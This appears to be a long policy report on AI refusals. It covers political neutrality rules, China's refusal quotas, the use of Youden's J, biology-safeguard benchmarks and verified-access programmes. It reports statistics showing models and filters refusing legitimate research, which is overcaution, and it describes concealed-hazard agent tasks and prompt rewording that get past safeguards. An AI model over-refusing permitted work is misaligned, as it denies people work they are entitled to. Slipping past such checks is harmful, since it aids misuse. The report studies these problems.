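Users lose less under OpenAI's approach than under Google's because OpenAI refers them to an official source. This works like a helpline referral, except that the source is free, quick and nearly always right, so few people have a reason to decline it. Google's restriction also blocked questions that involved no deadline or danger, such as which party a politician belongs to. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so that year's accuracy figures are no longer a good argument for refusing to answer.

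Political refusals can also be lopsided. In November 2025, Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 about 5%, while xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none and Meta's Llama 4 about 9%. These results call for some caution because Anthropic built the test and scored its own models. Pairing the prompts is still a good method because it separates models that decline to praise either candidate, which is merely unhelpful, from models that take a side by declining to praise only one.

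### Neutrality as a condition of US government contracts

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance for applying these principles that December. If a supplier breaks the resulting contract terms, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing its model. By early 2026, no agency had publicly ended a contract for this reason.

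The order restricts what the government buys and doesn't forbid companies to sell partisan chatbots to other customers. But a supplier may not want to train two versions, so the government's preferences could still affect what the public gets. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a refusal rate. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to exclude, so the officials who judge a model's neutrality work for a government that has already taken a side on one of the disputed subjects.

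### China's quotas for refusals

Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has specified how providers should test for compliance. A provider should keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draw at least 300 from each set to test the model.

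| Questions | Required refusal rate | In a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Those the model should refuse | At least 95% | At least 285 refusals |
| Those the model should answer | At most 5% | At most 15 refusals |

The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators expect providers to meet it when registering a service before its public launch. The authorities can order a company to correct or suspend a service. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, they took action against more than 3,500 AI products for various violations.

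The second row, which limits how many harmless questions a model may refuse, is better designed than anything in the American laws, none of which sets such a limit. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything that mentions politics. But the provider compiles the questions and could choose easy ones. The quotas also don't test whether the forbidden subjects should be forbidden, so a model could meet both limits and still keep a citizen from learning about a massacre.

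In a 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The gap is far larger than the few percentage points between American models in Anthropic's test, although the two tests used different questions. Refusal rates understate the censorship, since a model can also answer with an official slogan or leave out the main event.

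People sometimes call a company's refusals censorship too. A user refused by one company can usually try a competitor, while a state's rule binds every provider in the country. The comparison is fairer if a few companies dominate the market and all refuse the same subjects, or if a government quietly pressures them to refuse.

### Who is protected, from whom, and who chose the topic

These cases suggest judging any limit on answers by whom it protects, from whom, and who chose the topic. A refusal to describe suicide methods protects users from harming themselves in a crisis, and clinicians with little to gain helped choose the topic. China's quotas mostly protect the state from its citizens, and the state chose the topics. Measuring a classifier's accuracy would not reveal this difference, because it could enforce either limit equally well.

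The test supports limits on professional advice less clearly. The New York bill would protect patients and tenants from bad answers, but also doctors and lawyers from a cheap competitor. To separate these effects, legislators could require evidence that users in a given situation do worse with the chatbot than with the help they would otherwise get. That evidence might be easy to find for the epilepsy patient, but it probably doesn't exist for a tenant with no lawyer.

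## Measuring dangerous requests missed and harmless ones refused

A system that restricts a topic has to tell dangerous requests about it from harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate doesn't show how well it does this. On a test with 50 dangerous requests and 50 harmless ones, a model that refuses only the dangerous requests and a model that refuses only the harmless ones both have a refusal rate of 50%.

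A high refusal rate can be misleading because it may include many refusals of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of them, more than any other model, including 91.5% of the harmless ones.

A fair description needs two rates: the share of dangerous requests refused and the share of harmless requests refused, or over-refusal rate. Youden's J, a score that comes from medical testing, combines them:

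J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect system scores 1. A system that refuses everything, refuses nothing, or refuses at random scores 0. A negative score means the system refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.04 because it refused 95.3% of the riskiest prompts and almost as many of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the best score, 0.79. It refused fewer than half of all the prompts, including 81.7% of the riskiest and 3% of the harmless ones.

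### When nearly every request is harmless

J gives a percentage point of missed dangerous requests the same weight as a percentage point of refused harmless ones, but in real use harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. When the base rate, the share of requests that are dangerous, is very low, even a small over-refusal rate blocks a huge number of harmless requests.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000,000 requests are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Those rates would just meet the two limits in China's standard for political questions. The filter stops 95 dangerous requests, misses 5 and blocks 49,995 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 527 blocked requests is dangerous. The table compares this filter with two alternatives.

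| Filter | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are right | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | 5 | 49,995 | 1 in 527 | 0.90 |
| The same, with wrongful blocks cut by 85% | 5 | 7,499 | 1 in 80 | 0.94 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 0.90 |

Cutting wrongful blocks by 85% spares more than 42,000 users but hardly changes J. The filter in the last row has almost the same J as the one in the first, but it blocks about 49,000 fewer harmless requests and misses five more dangerous ones. Choosing between them requires estimating how much harm those five would do, as in the rule for setting a classifier's boundary.

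The 85% comes from Fable 5's August update, but Anthropic was counting all biology fallbacks, including any that were justified. When dangerous requests are this rare, readers can learn almost nothing from the total about how many the filter misses. In the example, total blocks fall by 84.8% if the improved filter still catches 95 dangerous requests and by 85.0% if it catches only 14, so a company could truthfully announce a drop of about 85% in either case.

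Companies can easily measure wrongful blocks from their own traffic. Specialists who read 1,000 of the requests the original filter blocked would find about 998 harmless ones. Finding the misses is much harder, because the five dangerous requests are among roughly 950,000 that got through. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would almost certainly find none. Developers therefore have to test the system with requests that experts have labelled as dangerous or harmless.

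### Three ways to test a biology safeguard

Three benchmarks from 2026 do this for biology, and they differ a good deal in what they put to the models.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, SecureBio's set of 542 prompts, which 15 specialists wrote by hand and reviewed over three rounds. The prompts fall into three risk sets. The first covers help with causing a catastrophe, such as obtaining a dangerous live pathogen, which models should refuse to nearly everyone. The second covers dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, which models should refuse to the public but provide to verified scientists. The third covers harmless biology, including basic questions about alarming subjects. The team gave each prompt to 52 models ten times, and three other models voted on whether each answer gave the user what they had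 asked for.

RefusalBench contains 47 sets of matched prompts, each with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use version of one protein-design task. Only the target protein changes, so if a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target must be the reason. In one set, the user wants to design a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to another protein. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version.

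*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. It used 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. For example, the user asks how to produce and purify "the protein in the FASTA file", and only analysing the sequence would reveal that the protein is toxic. The team ran each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it three times on every task.

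| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 542 single prompts | 141 single prompts | 107 agent tasks |
| Items treated as dangerous | 249 on catastrophic harm, 149 on dual-use research | 47 on the most dangerous pathogens and on toxins | 46 with a concealed hazard |
| Items treated as harmless or legitimate | 144 | 47 | 61 |
| Dangerous items refused | 5.6% to 96.4% | 0% to 100% | 1% to 62% |
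| Harmless or legitimate items refused | 0% to 23.7% | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% |

Across all 141 prompts, refusal rates in RefusalBench ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to Kimi's 94.6%.

### Why over-refusal looks rare in one test and common in another

Most of the 52 models in BioTIER answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore calls over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode". But in BioSecBench-Refusal, nearly every combination refused routine research more often than concealed hazards, so J would be negative for those combinations.

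The teams' choice of models does not fully explain the difference, because the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused no more than about 2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts but 57.9% of RefusalBench's and about 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

Much of the gap probably arises because the teams defined "harmless" differently. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short, conceptual questions that a student or journalist might ask. It classes professional questions about engineering viruses as dual-use and counts refusing them as correct. Wintermute and colleagues drew their routine tasks from this kind of professional research, so they count a refusal as blocking legitimate work.

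One routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal is to design binders, small proteins that attach to a target, for a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. The RefusalBench prompt about a bacterial toxin also asks for a binder, but RefusalBench counts a refusal as a success. A model that refused both would gain on one benchmark and lose on the other for nearly the same decision. BioSecBench-Refusal's classification seems more sensible, because a binder can neutralise a toxin. However, Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a cautious developer might choose to refuse some.

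Concealed danger explains the other half of the result, the agents' low refusal rate on hazardous requests. BioTIER's dangerous prompts mostly state what the user wants, but in BioSecBench-Refusal an agent has to find the danger before it can refuse. A low score on BioSecBench-Refusal may therefore mean that the system didn't understand the biology, even if it would have refused a plainly worded request.

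Agents also have more chances to be stopped. If a filter wrongly triggers on 2% of the steps in a harmless task, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task would fail about a third of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because RefusalBench also found a lot of over-refusal using single prompts. But it gives companies that sell agents a good reason not to rely on results from single questions.

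### Keywords, filters and the model's own judgement

Wintermute and colleagues think the refusals respond mainly to surface wording. Routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the concealed hazards were written to avoid obvious warning terms. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. The combinations therefore differed mostly in how often they refused and very little in how well they distinguished the two kinds of task.

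The correlation doesn't prove that keywords are responsible, since a filter that reacts to anything resembling advanced biology would produce the same pattern. RefusalBench provides some evidence for a more complicated explanation. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Names of dangerous organisms can't explain the difference, because neither group of prompts contained any. Weidener and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safeguards react to how directly someone could use the answer, but they didn't test reworded prompts and can't rule out that phrases about design were enough to cause the refusals.

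In BioSecBench-Refusal, most refusals came from filters that the companies run alongside their models. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. A filter that acts immediately prevents the model from examining the file, so it can block an antivenom project without any check of the project's purpose.

The team also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok models then correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were simply given the task. The improvement is small, and the comparison covers few cases because the filters had blocked so many attempts. Asking for a safety review also prompts the model to look for a problem, unlike an ordinary user's request.

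A filter may miss hazardous tasks even when it can read the files. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, staff at LatchBio, a company that helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, tested several freely available classifiers on 33 hazardous tasks and 40 routine ones. They put the contents of the files directly into the text the classifiers read, but the classifiers still failed to flag the hazardous tasks effectively. The test covered only separate classifiers, and a large company's whole system may do better.

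Grok 4.6 gave the most encouraging result for a model's own judgement. According to LatchBio, it was the only model tested that refused more than half of the concealed hazards and completed more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all its refusals came from the model itself. In one task it detected that a harmless cover story didn't match the attached file, and in others it identified viral genomes that had been cut into fragments. It helped with work on neutralising toxins but refused to redesign them.

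More than half is still a modest standard, since a system could meet it while missing 45% of the hazards and refusing 45% of the legitimate work, for a J of 0.10. But the result does show that the pattern in the earlier results is not inevitable.

Reflection, an American developer, found another sign that judgement improves with ability while training its open-weight model Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company increased the size of the model that taught Beam about safety from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the training data or method. Over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while the success rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. The company made this comparison early in training, using a preliminary test, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

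### How the scoring changes the ranking

Even on one benchmark, J depends on which requests count as dangerous. Weidener and colleagues' main calculation uses the dual-use prompts from the matched sets. Their alternative uses 15 separate prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose.

| Model | J with dual-use research prompts | J with openly harmful prompts |
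|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results look poor if it should refuse dual-use research, but excellent if it should refuse only openly harmful requests. Choosing between these standards means deciding what the public should be able to ask, which the table can't determine. The online ranking, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, now uses the version with openly harmful prompts, which gives better scores to models that help with research on dangerous organisms.

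A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help with 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, typically adding caveats or leaving out important parts. Nine of the 18 frontier models in the study often did something similar. Such an answer might be a good safe completion, or it might contain a dangerous method with a disclaimer added. The graders didn't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker, so readers can't tell from the scores which kind a model gave.

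The instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's question also affect how often it refuses. Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of these instructions on five models, using 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's two models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, mainly because one version included an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A customer may therefore learn very little about a product built on one of those three models from the model's published score.

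Different teams can also get different results from the same model. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of the prompts in RefusalBench but fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones in BioTIER. The choice of prompts alone seems unlikely to explain this, and a filter at a company that hosts the model or a grading mistake could have contributed. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts when SecureBio ran the test and 61.3% when Reflection did. OpenAI can't alter a model that people have already downloaded, so the 14-point gap must come from how the teams ran or graded the test. Reflection used different graders, one of which was GPT-OSS-120B itself. A ten-point difference between two teams' scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer.

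A high overall refusal rate can hide a serious gap. Four Claude models had the best refusal rates on BioTIER's dangerous prompts, between 94.1% and 96.4%, but a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts they answered. Most of the 52 models tested answered every prompt on that theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety reasons. An attacker who needed help with it would meet few refusals, even from a model that refuses 96% of dangerous prompts overall.

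### Scores for newer models

SecureBio and Reflection have since run BioTIER on several newer models. The table adds the highest-scoring Claude model from the original study for comparison.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% | 0.65 |
| Muse Glimmer, open-weight | 77.1% | At least 97.7% | At least 0.75 |
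| Beam, open-weight | 64.6% | 97.2% | 0.62 |

SecureBio ran this test of GPT-5.6 Sol with the model's usual safeguards on. The scores for Muse Glimmer and Beam come from Reflection's technical report of November 2026, which compares 13 open-weight models. SecureBio found in its original study that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, but this is no longer true. Ten of the 13 models still refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous prompts, which weakens any limits other companies put on their models.

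Muse Glimmer does at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on J, but it answered 22.9% of the dangerous prompts, compared with 3.6% for Sonnet. A developer worried mainly about a catastrophe would prefer Sonnet, and a university teaching biology would probably prefer Muse Glimmer.

Reflection also tested Beam on its own set of harmful and harmless requests, which covers subjects besides biology. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore wrongly refused 18.5% of harmless requests on this test, compared with 2.8% on the other. Reflection could have given very different impressions of the model by publishing only one figure or the other.

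### Safeguards that change within weeks

A company can change a filter without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues found that this matters when they repeated BioTIER on four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in the first run | Dangerous prompts refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
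| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's rise coincided with a switch from refusals by the model to refusals by a filter. All four models' answer rates on harmless prompts stayed within about two points of where they started. Google therefore appears to have blocked many more dangerous requests while refusing hardly any more of the harmless ones in the test. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce one error rate without raising the other much, at least when it starts from a weak safeguard. The changes at OpenAI and xAI went in the wrong direction and brought little visible benefit, because their models already answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

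A new version of a model can also perform worse than the last. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused about 33% of the harmless prompts, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals brought no benefit on this test, and J fell by 65%. The harmless refusal rate fell to 57% with Opus 4.8, according to Applied Scientific Intelligence, although two of the three grading models had changed by then.

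LatchBio likewise found that the version of Grok 4.6 it praised behaved much better than versions it had tested earlier under the same name. A customer who chose or rejected Grok 4.6 based on the earlier results would have relied on outdated information.

If a law requires a company to pass a test only before launch, later changes would go untested. Regulators could require a new test after every significant change to a filter, and unannounced tests in between. They would need to keep some prompts secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its system to pass. Marshall and colleagues hold back a set of prompts partly to detect this. The results should include the date and, ideally, whether the model or a filter refused.

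### What the benchmarks can't measure

A benchmark with 144 harmless prompts is too small to measure very low over-refusal rates. A system that wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests will refuse about seven of the 144. At a rate of 0.1% or 0.01%, it will usually refuse none, although those rates mean about 1,000 and 100 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests. Developers need much larger sets of ordinary questions to tell such rates apart. Many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are also close to the boundary with dangerous requests, so a high refusal rate on them may overstate how often most users are wrongly refused.

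Refusals can also distort tests of ability, including those that developers use to decide whether a restriction is necessary. *Same Biology, Different Scores* points out that standard multiple-choice tests don't separate answers that a safety filter blocked from answers the model didn't know. Beam, for example, rarely refused, so its score on one test of advanced biology rises only from 37.9% to 39.8% if refusals are left out. Frequent refusals by one unreleased model on a protein-design test limited what SecureBio could conclude.

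BioTIER doesn't check whether answers to dangerous prompts are correct. It tests only single prompts without jailbreak attempts, so a patient attacker may get quite different results.

No benchmark counts requests that people never make. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped create the benchmark, on using frontier AI for his work: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Scientists in his position may stop asking about certain subjects, and the AI company would then record fewer wrongful blocks even though its filter had driven users away. Some attackers may give up for the same reason, and the company's figures would also omit that success.

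The scores also don't show what people do after a refusal. A researcher might get the answer from another company's model in a minute, or might lose a week because the work was set up around the model that refused. Either case counts as one wrongful refusal. A company could learn more by asking a sample of blocked users what they did next, although people with something to hide wouldn't answer honestly.

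The harm averted is the hardest to measure. A filter that refuses 95% of dangerous prompts in a test may not prevent 95% of attacks, or even one, because that also depends on uplift and the other factors in the estimate of harm avoided. Improving the refusal rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of missed prompts, but it prevents no harm if the attackers who would cause it can get an answer by rewording their prompts.

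## Giving verified professionals wider access

Penetration testers have to write exploits and vaccine researchers have to grow viruses, so a limit that suits the general public can stop both from doing their jobs. Verified access lifts part of the limit for people the supplier has vetted and keeps it for everyone else. BioTIER has a middle set of prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public but answer for verified scientists, which requires someone to verify the scientists.

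Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask how to keep a virus alive means harm, and vetting turns away 99% of those people along with 20% of the honest ones. Among the people who pass, about 1 in 80,000 means harm. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for how much damage each person could do. A malicious person who passes is probably a trained scientist with a laboratory, who could do much more with the answer than a random member of the public. In the decision rule, vetting lowers p but raises H.

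### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed rules for its security programme. Its current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single tier in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
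| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Applicants start in an online portal. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work and how they will use Claude. Organisations also attest that they have certain protections, such as logins that need more than a password.

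Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work professionally. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

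Approval doesn't remove all the limits. The biology safeguards don't change, and every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline), mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious intent. In an approval email from September, Anthropic (2026) told a new member that its systems would continue to block ransomware development. Members still encounter wrongful blocks in permitted work, and the email linked to a form for contesting them.

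Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and people review some of what its automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

Some defenders learn about the programme only when a block interrupts their work. AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog, describes an attempt to get Claude Code's help analysing a worm that targeted Claude Code. Claude refused, and the refusal notice linked to the programme. This happened under the old single-level system. In July, Anthropic was still aiming to decide on applications under that system within two business days.

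### How the other programmes compare

Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. It began in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*.

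Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company developed its biology access with the US government. The programme was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

OpenAI has gone further in one respect by training a separate model for vetted biologists. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and runs no filter that blocks its answers in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors its use, but vetting is the main safeguard. If a dangerous applicant passes vetting, OpenAI has fewer ways to stop a harmful answer than Anthropic has in its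 security programme, where classifiers stay on.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse on virology troubleshooting, because OpenAI had not specifically trained it in virology. Choosing what to train a specialist model on is a sensible extra precaution, since a chemist designing a heart drug doesn't need a model that is better at virology.

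OpenAI also has an older arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and a security programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

| Programme | Who can join | What approval changes | Numbers and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations securing critical software | Access to Mythos | About 200 organisations by June 2026; members moved to Specialized Access in October |
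| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life science professionals | Looser biology safeguards | By invitation in early September 2026 |
| Life science special access (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | No number or deadline on the programme's page |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (OpenAI) | Approved research organisations and government bodies | A specialist model with fewer refusals | Research preview since June 2026; no number in the system card |
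| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified defenders | Access to the GPT-5.4-Cyber model | Running by the end of April 2026 |

### What defenders have found

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The total shows that the work is useful, but nobody has published how many of these flaws the partners would have found with an ordinary model, so it is unclear how much the wider access added.

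Suppose researchers use a frontier model to audit open-source software that runs on most websites and find a critical flaw. If news of it leaks before the maintainers have a fix, attackers with similar models can start looking for it too. Website owners may then have to limit access to their sites until they can install an update.

If criminals ran the same audit first, website owners wouldn't know they needed a fix. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models early, but a weaker one for verified access in particular, because open-source code is public and some publicly available models, including Fable 5.1, can already search it for flaws. Wider access matters more at the next step, when a defender wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable or test whether a particular server is exposed.

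A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A website operator who applied for Defense Access on the day of such a leak might wait two days for approval, which could be most of the dangerous period. Suppliers should therefore encourage hospitals, banks and software maintainers to apply before they need access.

Finding flaws quickly can also produce more reports than maintainers can handle. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts now see fixing flaws as the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing, despite its discoveries, had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Attackers could also steal lists of unfixed flaws.

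### Small laboratories, freelancers and poorer countries

A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, which covers most of a penetration tester's work. A small biology laboratory without an OpenAI service agreement can't join the special access programme, because applicants must ask their account representative for a form. Large companies have lawyers and compliance staff to handle the paperwork, and they tend to have the security controls that suppliers demand, such as managed devices and background checks.

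Some remedies deal with cost. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. These help poorly funded laboratories pay for Claude but don't by themselves loosen any of its limits on biology. A university could widen access more by applying once and vouching for its small research groups, with a safety officer responsible for who gets in.

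Location can also count against an applicant. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities to another use or compel access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team can fail on legal environment and compelled access because of its government, regardless of its own conduct.

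One way around this is to share the model's results but not the model itself. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's systems, provided the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It also offers free scans to open-source projects. A hospital in a country that Anthropic distrusts could benefit from either, but outsiders would decide what to check and when.

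Vague criteria make all this harder to challenge. OpenAI says it considers "a range of governance and safety indicators" for its special access programme, which gives a rejected laboratory little idea what to improve. Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence are much better, though supplying that evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Very precise criteria would make applications easier to fake, but suppliers could still give each rejected applicant a reason and publish rejection rates by country and type of organisation.

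### Approved users who shouldn't have access

Credentials are much better evidence of training and employment than of intent. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found requests made through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus.

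These people might well have passed an identity check. A supplier has a better chance of catching them by comparing what they do with what they said they would do, as OpenAI does when it looks for use "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". A supplier can also forbid some work outright. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, even for the company's trusted biodefence partners.

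Accounts can also be stolen. A criminal with a Red Team login has a model that writes exploits, and the activity may look like the owner's normal work. Anthropic limits this risk by capping the number of users, restricting access to the team named in the application, and requiring logins that a fake website can't capture. Even Defense Access will require these logins from 15 December 2026. If an organisation using the Claude Console exceeds its cap, every workspace loses access until the number of users comes back down. These rules add to the burden on small teams.

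### Who should do the checking

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares these programmes with banks' "know your customer" checks. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies write their own rules, while banks check customers under laws that regulators enforce. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it also makes the second decision itself.

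Anthropic also has an interest in who gets access. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) says that the company has begun its own drug discovery programmes, including for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It could therefore have to decide whether a rival drug developer gets the model that its own scientists use. No evidence suggests that it has abused this position, but a rejected competitor would have reason to wonder whether it had.

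Government verification would remove that conflict and could build on existing checks. The United States already registers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and screens the people who handle them. An AI company could accept that registration as proof of a legitimate purpose, but it covers only a small part of biology, and most foreign laboratories have nothing equivalent. Government involvement also brings politics into the decision. The US government helps Anthropic vet its top security tier, but a few months earlier it had tried to make contractors cut all commercial ties with the company. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux worries that Anthropic's warnings about biology will lead to government overreach that slows research.

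An independent body seems a better choice for most applicants. It could check a laboratory or security firm once and issue a credential that every supplier accepts. Applicants could appeal its decisions to people who don't sell AI models. At present a firm such as Escape, which tests software for flaws, joins OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes separately. A shared credential would save work, but one mistaken approval or stolen credential could give the wrong person access to several companies' models. Each supplier would still need to monitor its own users and be able to suspend them quickly.

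That monitoring reduces users' privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Security teams' conversations may contain details of unfixed flaws, and biologists' may reveal an unpatented drug. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form at first ruled out organisations whose contracts forbade Anthropic to keep their data. Some of them can now join under an exemption. Anthropic is also developing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, which should reduce the risk of a leak at Anthropic. The customer would then hold the evidence of any misuse it committed, so Anthropic would have to make sure that it can still inspect the records and that the customer can't secretly delete them.

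## Enforcing limits when other models lack them

Someone who fails a supplier's vetting can try another company's model or download an open-weight one that has no vetting. A limit on one model therefore stops only people who can't switch. The estimate of harm avoided includes only attackers in this position, and the share of such attackers shrinks whenever a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

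### How far behind open-weight models are

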